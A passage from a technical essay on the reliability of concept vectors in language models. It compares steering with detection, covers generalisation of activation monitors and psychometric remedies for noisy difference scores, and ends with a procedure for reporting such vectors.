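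Gao and colleagues begin with the fact that a space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. For each input, Gao and colleagues imagine an axis running from the model's current activation to one that would produce fluent text showing the concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs will usually point partly to one side of this axis. The sideways part helps the concept appear in some sectors around the axis and delays or suppresses it in others, and these sectors differ between inputs. The hypothesis is named after the axis and its surrounding sectors.

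Gao and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the sectors from the axis alone. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could be one unit of the third concept, or one unit of each of the first two. The same sideways push might help in one case and interfere in the other.

They tested three predictions on 100 concepts, using Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat:

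- **The sideways part speeds up steering but makes it less stable.** When they shrank this part, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, and the text also stayed coherent for longer.
- **Steerability depends on the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis.** It correlated with a product of powers of sin θ and cos θ. This is weak evidence, because they chose the powers that gave the highest correlation.
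- **Inputs with similar axes can respond differently.** The similarity between two inputs' axes had a correlation of only −0.034 with the difference in the strength they needed.

The hypothesis predicts the third result, but imprecise measurements of the strength needed could also produce a near-zero correlation. Gao and colleagues found more direct evidence by testing individual inputs. They moved an activation around the axis, mapped how likely a target sentence became, and found favourable and unfavourable sectors that stayed in roughly the same place along the length of the axis. However, much of this could have a simpler explanation that doesn't require cylinders, which is that later layers respond differently to different inputs.

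Under either explanation, a vector's failure to steer on one input is weak evidence that the vector is noisy. But overlapping directions can also distort monitoring scores, as they do for the nervousness and carelessness vectors.

### Four combinations

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared detection and steering in Gemma 2 2B. For output format, one direction separated answers that wrapped data in code-formatting marks from answers that didn't, and adding the same direction removed the marks in all 32 test queries.

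A mean-difference vector perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real things, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. A refusal direction taken from the model's output vocabulary detected invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Adding the part of this direction orthogonal to another detector raised refusals from 12 to 16 out of 20, which is weak evidence that the direction steers well. Gangloff's writing vectors are a clearer example of good steering with poor detection, because they promoted the concept's name more than any other token but detected the concept only weakly.

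| Detection | Steering | Example | What it implies about the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Output format | Later layers probably use it as expected, though it may include unwanted components |
| Good | None or backwards | Inverted vectors, invented things | It carries information, which later layers ignore or use differently; it may still work as a monitor |
| Poor | Good | Writing vectors | It can produce the behaviour without showing whether the concept is present, so it is unsuitable as a monitor |
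| Poor | Poor | A vector built from too few pairs | It may be noisy or come from the wrong layer, or the concept may have no single direction |

The cosine between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not reliably show which row applies, because many different directions can detect the same concept. Galeone and colleagues found that even for output format, a mean-difference vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that steered it.

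### Detection in new circumstances

A vector that has no effect on behaviour may track something that merely accompanies the concept. The invented names in Galeone and colleagues' detection test were obviously fake, so the vector might partly detect odd names, in which case it could miss a plausible invention such as the "Treaty of Valmora". A feature that the model uses to produce its answer seems more likely to remain informative when the texts change.

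*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument. Across tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions, features with a distinctive causal role most robustly predicted whether the model answered correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input.

A later test on computer code had mixed results. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two models whether programs they had written were correct, then tried to predict when the models' verdicts were right. They looked for six dimensions that controlled the verdict, meaning that copying those dimensions from one input to another also transferred the verdict. They then trained one classifier on these dimensions and another on the full activation.

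In Qwen3-Coder, the classifier using the six dimensions and the one using the full activation both had an AUROC of 0.76 on the programming language used for training. On other languages, the six-dimension classifier fell to 0.73 and the full-activation classifier to 0.67. Random sets of six dimensions did worse, so using fewer dimensions does not explain the advantage. In gpt-oss-20b, however, causal methods had no significant advantage. At some of its layers, copying the six dimensions transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time, but those dimensions predicted whether the verdict was right no better than random ones. Causal methods did not reliably carry over to a different set of programming problems in either model.

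The argument also applies only to vectors with no causal role. Inverted vectors steer backwards, but their effects on behaviour are strong and consistent, so the inversion is not evidence that they will stop detecting the concept.

A direction that has a causal role in the model can still fail as a detector in a new context. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two reasons. The direction may include features that merely occurred alongside the concept in the original texts, or the model may represent the concept differently in the new context. A steering test on the original texts might give some warning of the first problem but not of the second. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found signs of the second problem when predicting whether answers were correct. Classifiers trained on one kind of task often failed on another, although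 new classifiers trained on that other task could work well.

In real use, inputs often change from short prompts to long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that monitors based on activations perform worse on long texts and conversations with many turns. A developer monitoring long conversations therefore needs to test the detector on them, even if its vector steers perfectly on short prompts.

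## Remedies for unreliable differences, old and new

When a monitor fails in use, adding more contrast pairs will help if the concept vector is noisy, but not if it measures the wrong thing. Psychologists have tried several ways of improving difference scores, and most have a counterpart for concept vectors.

### More trials and more pairs

The simplest remedy is to measure more. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, gave more than 250 people a set of 14 tasks, mostly tests of memory and perception. To find the reliability of L trials, they split each person's trials at random into two batches of L, correlated the two scores across people, and averaged the result over 1,000 splits. They then described each task with one number, C, by rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula:

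reliability = L/(L + C).

C is the number of trials that gives a reliability of 0.5. A reliability of 0.8 takes 4C trials, and 0.9 takes 9C.

Concept vectors follow the same rule. Two vectors built from n pairs each have an expected cosine of n/(n + s), where the noise ratio s corresponds to C. A researcher can therefore use a pilot set of pairs to estimate roughly how many more are needed. Kadlec and colleagues offer an online tool that does this for cognitive tasks.

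More trials on one day cannot average out whatever was unusual about that day. Kadlec and colleagues found that time between sessions affected some kinds of task more than others, and they warn that a stable score may require several sessions. Topics and templates have the same role for concept vectors. If a share q of the noise variance comes from the topic, then k topics with m pairs each are worth

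1/(q/k + (1 − q)/(km))

independent pairs. When q is one half, the results are:

| Topics | Pairs per topic | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 25 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 20 |

A researcher with ten topics gains almost nothing by writing more than ten pairs on each. Even with unlimited topics, any unwanted difference that all the pairs share will remain.

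### Stronger contrasts

Another way to improve a difference score is to make the true differences larger. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina and colleagues redesigned three tasks to make the misleading information harder to ignore. They used large characters, placed the flanker arrows close together, and varied the target's position so that people could not focus on it in advance.

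In some versions, a third of the trials required a second response, based on the information people had just tried to ignore. Anyone who had blurred their vision to avoid reading a Stroop word would get this response wrong. Kucina and colleagues also combined the Stroop task with the Simon task, in which an object's position on the screen conflicts with the key a person must press.

The table shows how many trials the versions presented as a video game needed to reach what Kucina and colleagues called reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9:

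| Task | Trials for "0.8" | Trials for "0.9" |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker | 48 or fewer | 72 |
| Stroop and Simon combined, with second response | 48 or fewer | 122 |
| Stroop, with second response | 67 | 199 |
| Simon, with second response | 109 | 397 |

By the same calculation, Hedge and colleagues' original flanker task needed 614 trials to reach a reliability of 0.9, and their Stroop task needed 520. The game was unnecessary, since a plain flanker task with the second response needed only 53.

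These reliabilities are lower than they look. The formula behind them is

L = 2r²/(η²(1 − r²)),

where L is the number of trials of each type and η is the standard deviation of people's true effects divided by that of the trial-to-trial noise. If r were the true share of the variance, it would not be squared. In this formula, r is instead the correlation between observed and true scores, and reliability is the square of that correlation. Their 0.8 is therefore a reliability of 0.64, and their 0.9 is 0.81. A reliability of 0.9 in the usual sense would take at least twice as many trials. The comparison between tasks still holds, because the same formula produced all the figures.

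The redesign may also have changed what the tasks measure. Kucina and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be less valid for studying people who cope with distraction by not taking it in.

The equivalent for concept vectors is to choose texts that show the concept more strongly. If the true mean difference doubles in length and the noise stays the same, s and the number of pairs needed both fall to a quarter. Adding instructions to the prompts seems to have worked this way for Braun, although the resulting vectors steered no better than the standard ones.

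A vector built from strong contrasts can also miss milder forms of a concept. Suppose mild flattery moves an activation by (1, 0), while blatant flattery moves it by (3, 3) because it also makes the text more excited. A vector built from blatant examples points along (0.71, 0.71). Mild flattery then scores 0.71, while an excited text with no flattery, at (0, 2), scores 1.41. Adding more blatant examples would make this error more consistent without correcting it.

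A model's usual behaviour can also make a contrast lopsided. In *PERSONA*, adding a vector for dependability raised the trait's average rating only from 93.5 to 93.7 out of 100, but subtracting it lowered the rating to 68.9. The model was already so dependable that the vector probably describes what happens when the model becomes unreliable. A researcher can still build a vector from extreme texts, but should test it on mild and moderate ones.

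### Regression instead of subtraction

Lord (1962), in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change*, used people's weights to explain the regression effect, the tendency for extreme first scores to be followed by less extreme ones. Lord advised researchers looking for causes of weight gain to hold initial weight constant, because otherwise they might find variables that merely correlate with initial weight.

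Lord also proposed a way to estimate an individual's true change, which Cronbach and Furby later extended. It uses multiple regression to predict the true gain from both observed scores. Suppose that a pretest has a reliability of 0.6, a posttest has a reliability of 0.9, each has a variance of 100, and they correlate at 0.6. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Find the covariance of the true gain with the pretest. This is the covariance between the tests minus the pretest's true variance, or 60 − 60 = 0.
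2. Find its covariance with the posttest, which is 90 − 60 = 30.
3. Use these in an ordinary multiple regression. The weights are −0.28 for the pretest and 0.47 for the posttest.

The pretest gets a negative weight even though it is unrelated to the true gain. It helps by removing the part of the posttest score that reflects where a student started.

Take a student who scored 10 points below average on the pretest and exactly average on the posttest. With x and y as the student's distances from the two group averages, three methods give:

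| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | y − x | 10 points above the average gain |
| Lord's estimate | 0.47y − 0.28x | 2.8 points above the average gain |
| Residual gain | y − 0.6x | 6 points above the predicted posttest score |

In this example, Lord's estimate accounts for 47% of the variance in true gains, compared with 38% for the raw gain. Cronbach and Furby showed that other information about the students, such as earlier test scores, could improve the estimate further if the sample was large enough to estimate the extra weights.

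The residual gain is the part of the posttest score that the pretest does not predict. Cronbach and Furby warned against treating it as a corrected gain, because the predicted part, which it leaves out, usually includes some real change. The residual gain identifies students who changed more than expected, but it does not measure how much they changed.

Their main advice was to avoid the difference and model the outcome directly. One of their examples measured skin conductance three times, at rest, under stress, and under stress again after a drug. They preferred to predict the final measurement from both earlier ones, estimating the weight of each from the data, rather than take the obvious approach of subtracting the resting measurement from the other two. They also listed the Stroop score among the concepts that psychologists define by subtraction, so their objection to fixing equal weights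 in advance applies to it too.

None of these remedies can correct for differences that nobody measured. If two groups of students differed before a course in ways that the pretest missed, adjusting for their pretest scores will not make the comparison fair.

#### Shrinking a vector

Lord's method does nothing for a mean-difference vector, because the average of the estimated gains equals the average of the raw gains. But a related idea, *shrinkage*, applies to the vector as a whole. Noise makes a vector too long on average, and the multiplier that gives the smallest expected squared error is

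1/(1 + s/n).

With s = 50 and 50 pairs, the shrinkage factor is 0.5, and applying it halves the expected squared error. This kind of shrinkage doesn't change the vector's direction, so every input keeps its rank on the monitor. It mainly helps to set the strength of steering.

Shrinking a vector toward another vector changes its direction. For example, averaging a noisy Yoruba sentiment vector with a more precise English one would make the result more repeatable but also bias it toward English. At the extreme, using only the English vector would give perfect agreement between any two samples of Yoruba texts, since neither would affect the result. The argument for shrinkage here is algebraic, so a researcher would need to check the combined vector on new Yoruba texts.

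#### Predicting the label

For concept vectors, the equivalent of modelling the outcome directly is training a classifier to predict whether a text shows the concept. If a monitor compares the current activation with one from the start of the conversation, Cronbach and Furby's advice would be to give the classifier both activations instead of their difference. For Llama 2 7B, that would double the number of weights from 4,096 to 8,192.

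Estimating more weights takes more data, and Said and colleagues found that classifier weights were already less repeatable than mean differences. Predicting the label may still be the best way to detect a concept, but the classifier's weights are a poor estimate of the concept's direction.

### Allowing for covariance

A mean-difference vector ignores how activations vary within each group. *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) takes this into account by using the direction

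w = Σ⁻¹(mean⁺ − mean⁻),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups. It gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and it can use one dimension to cancel noise in another.

Suppose that a concept raises the first number in an activation by 2 and has no effect on the second. Both numbers have a variance of 1 within each group, and they correlate at 0.8 because the topic affects both. The mean difference points along (1, 0), but LDA gives the direction (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second number removes much of the noise in the first without changing the concept's effect, just as in a residual gain.

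The table compares these directions with a compromise direction. For each, it gives the discriminability index d′, the share of texts that a halfway cut-off classifies correctly, and the cosine with the mean difference.

| Direction | d′ | Correct | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 2.0 | 84% | 1.00 |
| Compromise, (1, −0.4) | 2.8 | 92% | 0.93 |
| LDA, (1, −0.8) | 3.3 | 95% | 0.78 |

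LDA detects the concept best, but its direction is 39 degrees away from the change that the concept produces, so steering with it would lower the second number, which the concept does not affect. LDA's accuracy also depends on the correlation between the two numbers staying the same. If they were uncorrelated in new texts, LDA would classify only 78% of the texts correctly, while the mean difference would still classify 84% correctly.

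#### The cost of estimating the covariance

Σ has three separate values in two dimensions, but about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. The 500 activations from 250 contrast pairs can vary within their groups along at most 498 dimensions, so the sample shows no within-group variance along about 3,600 others. LDA would treat any chance difference between the groups along those dimensions as perfect evidence of which group an activation belongs to.

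This may be why LDA separated Braun's training activations so well. Across the 36 datasets, LDA's d′ values did not correlate significantly with those for the mean difference.

The usual solution is to add a constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. The compromise in the table comes from adding 1. A larger constant moves the direction closer to the mean difference. Researchers with few pairs need a larger constant, so they end up with a direction close to the simple method's anyway.

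#### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that a classifier is the wrong tool for finding a concept's direction. They reverse the regression, predicting each number in the activation from the label instead of the label from the activation. The slope for each number is

covariance of the number with the label / variance of the label.

They call the resulting list of slopes a *pattern*. With two labels, it points in the same direction as the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, it is (1, 0), the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

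Pahde and colleagues tested this on image datasets in which they controlled a concept, such as a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions. They defined the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without the concept. At every convolutional layer of one network, on three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better.

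The first result follows partly from the test's design, because the true direction was itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The second result is a reason to use different vectors for different purposes. Pahde and colleagues say a classifier may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. A pattern is a mean difference, so it also includes any unwanted component that correlates with the label.

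### Projecting out an unwanted direction

A researcher who knows what the unwanted component is can remove its direction, p, from the concept vector, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with neutral directions in their emotion vectors.

If the researcher estimates p as the normalised mean difference between long and short texts, the corrected vector gives both groups the same average score. Using a classifier's weights for p does not guarantee this, for the reason Pahde and colleagues identified.

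Projecting out an imprecise estimate p leaves some of the unwanted component behind. If p has a cosine of 0.9 with the true length direction, √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the component's original magnitude remains. With a cosine of 0.5, 87% remains. A direction estimated from a few dozen pairs may therefore need as much checking as the concept vector.

Removing p can also remove part of the concept. If the concept has a cosine of 0.5 with p, even a perfect concept vector will have a cosine of only 0.87 with the concept after the correction. If the concept's cosine with p is 0.9, that figure falls to 0.44. Such overlap is most likely when the concept and the property p represents occur together in the texts used to estimate p. For example, if most of the long messages express annoyance, a "length" direction will include annoyance. Said and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the two activations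 in each pair before comparing long pairs with short ones.

Pahde and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers show that correcting for an irrelevant feature can reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned networks to stop using the feature's direction, which is a stronger intervention than correcting a vector but carries the same risk. One network, ResNet-18, had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. Using the pattern as the timestamp's direction raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, but lowered it on clean images from 84% to 76%. Using classifier weights instead reduced accuracy on clean images less, but raised accuracy on timestamped images to at most 60%. With another network and a real feature, the plasters in some photographs, using the pattern lowered accuracy by three percentage points both on images with the feature and on images without it.

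Where possible, balancing the unwanted feature when writing the pairs is safer than removing it later by projection. Projection is more useful for existing texts, and researchers should report results with and without it.

### A procedure for reporting a concept vector

The order of testing matters, because a failure at one stage can make later results impossible to interpret. A researcher could proceed as follows:

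1. **Split by topic.** Keep all the pairs on a topic together, and use separate topics to choose the layer. State how many pairs, topics, templates and authors there are.
2. **Report agreement.** Give the split-half agreement with an interval, along with the vector's cosine with obvious unwanted directions such as length. In Said and colleagues' simulations, intervals calculated by leaving out one topic at a time contained the correct value 93% to nearly 100% of the time. If agreement is low, add topics before anything else.
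3. **Test fresh templates.** Ask someone else to design new pairs from a definition of the concept, without seeing the originals. If the new vector points elsewhere, more pairs from the old templates will not help.
4. **Repeat the monitoring score.** Score ordinary texts from the intended setting, then score reworded versions and use a second vector. Report the size of the error as well as the reliability, which depends on how varied the texts are. If the scores are unstable although the direction is not, try allowing for covariance.
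5. **Test steering.** Report the effect on individual inputs, including the share that move the wrong way. By this stage, the researcher will know whether a failure could be due to a noisy vector.

In a careful study of the Hausa sentiment direction in Gemma 4 E4B, Said and colleagues completed the first two steps. Their closest substitute for a fresh template was a set of English pairs that people had translated into Hausa. But the 95% interval for the cosine between the two vectors ran from −0.018 to 0.877, which is too wide to show whether pairs from new authors would give a different direction. Said and colleagues did not score reworded messages, which a developer would need to do before using the vector as a monitor. They also did not steer with the vector, which a developer would need to try before using it to change the model's behaviour.
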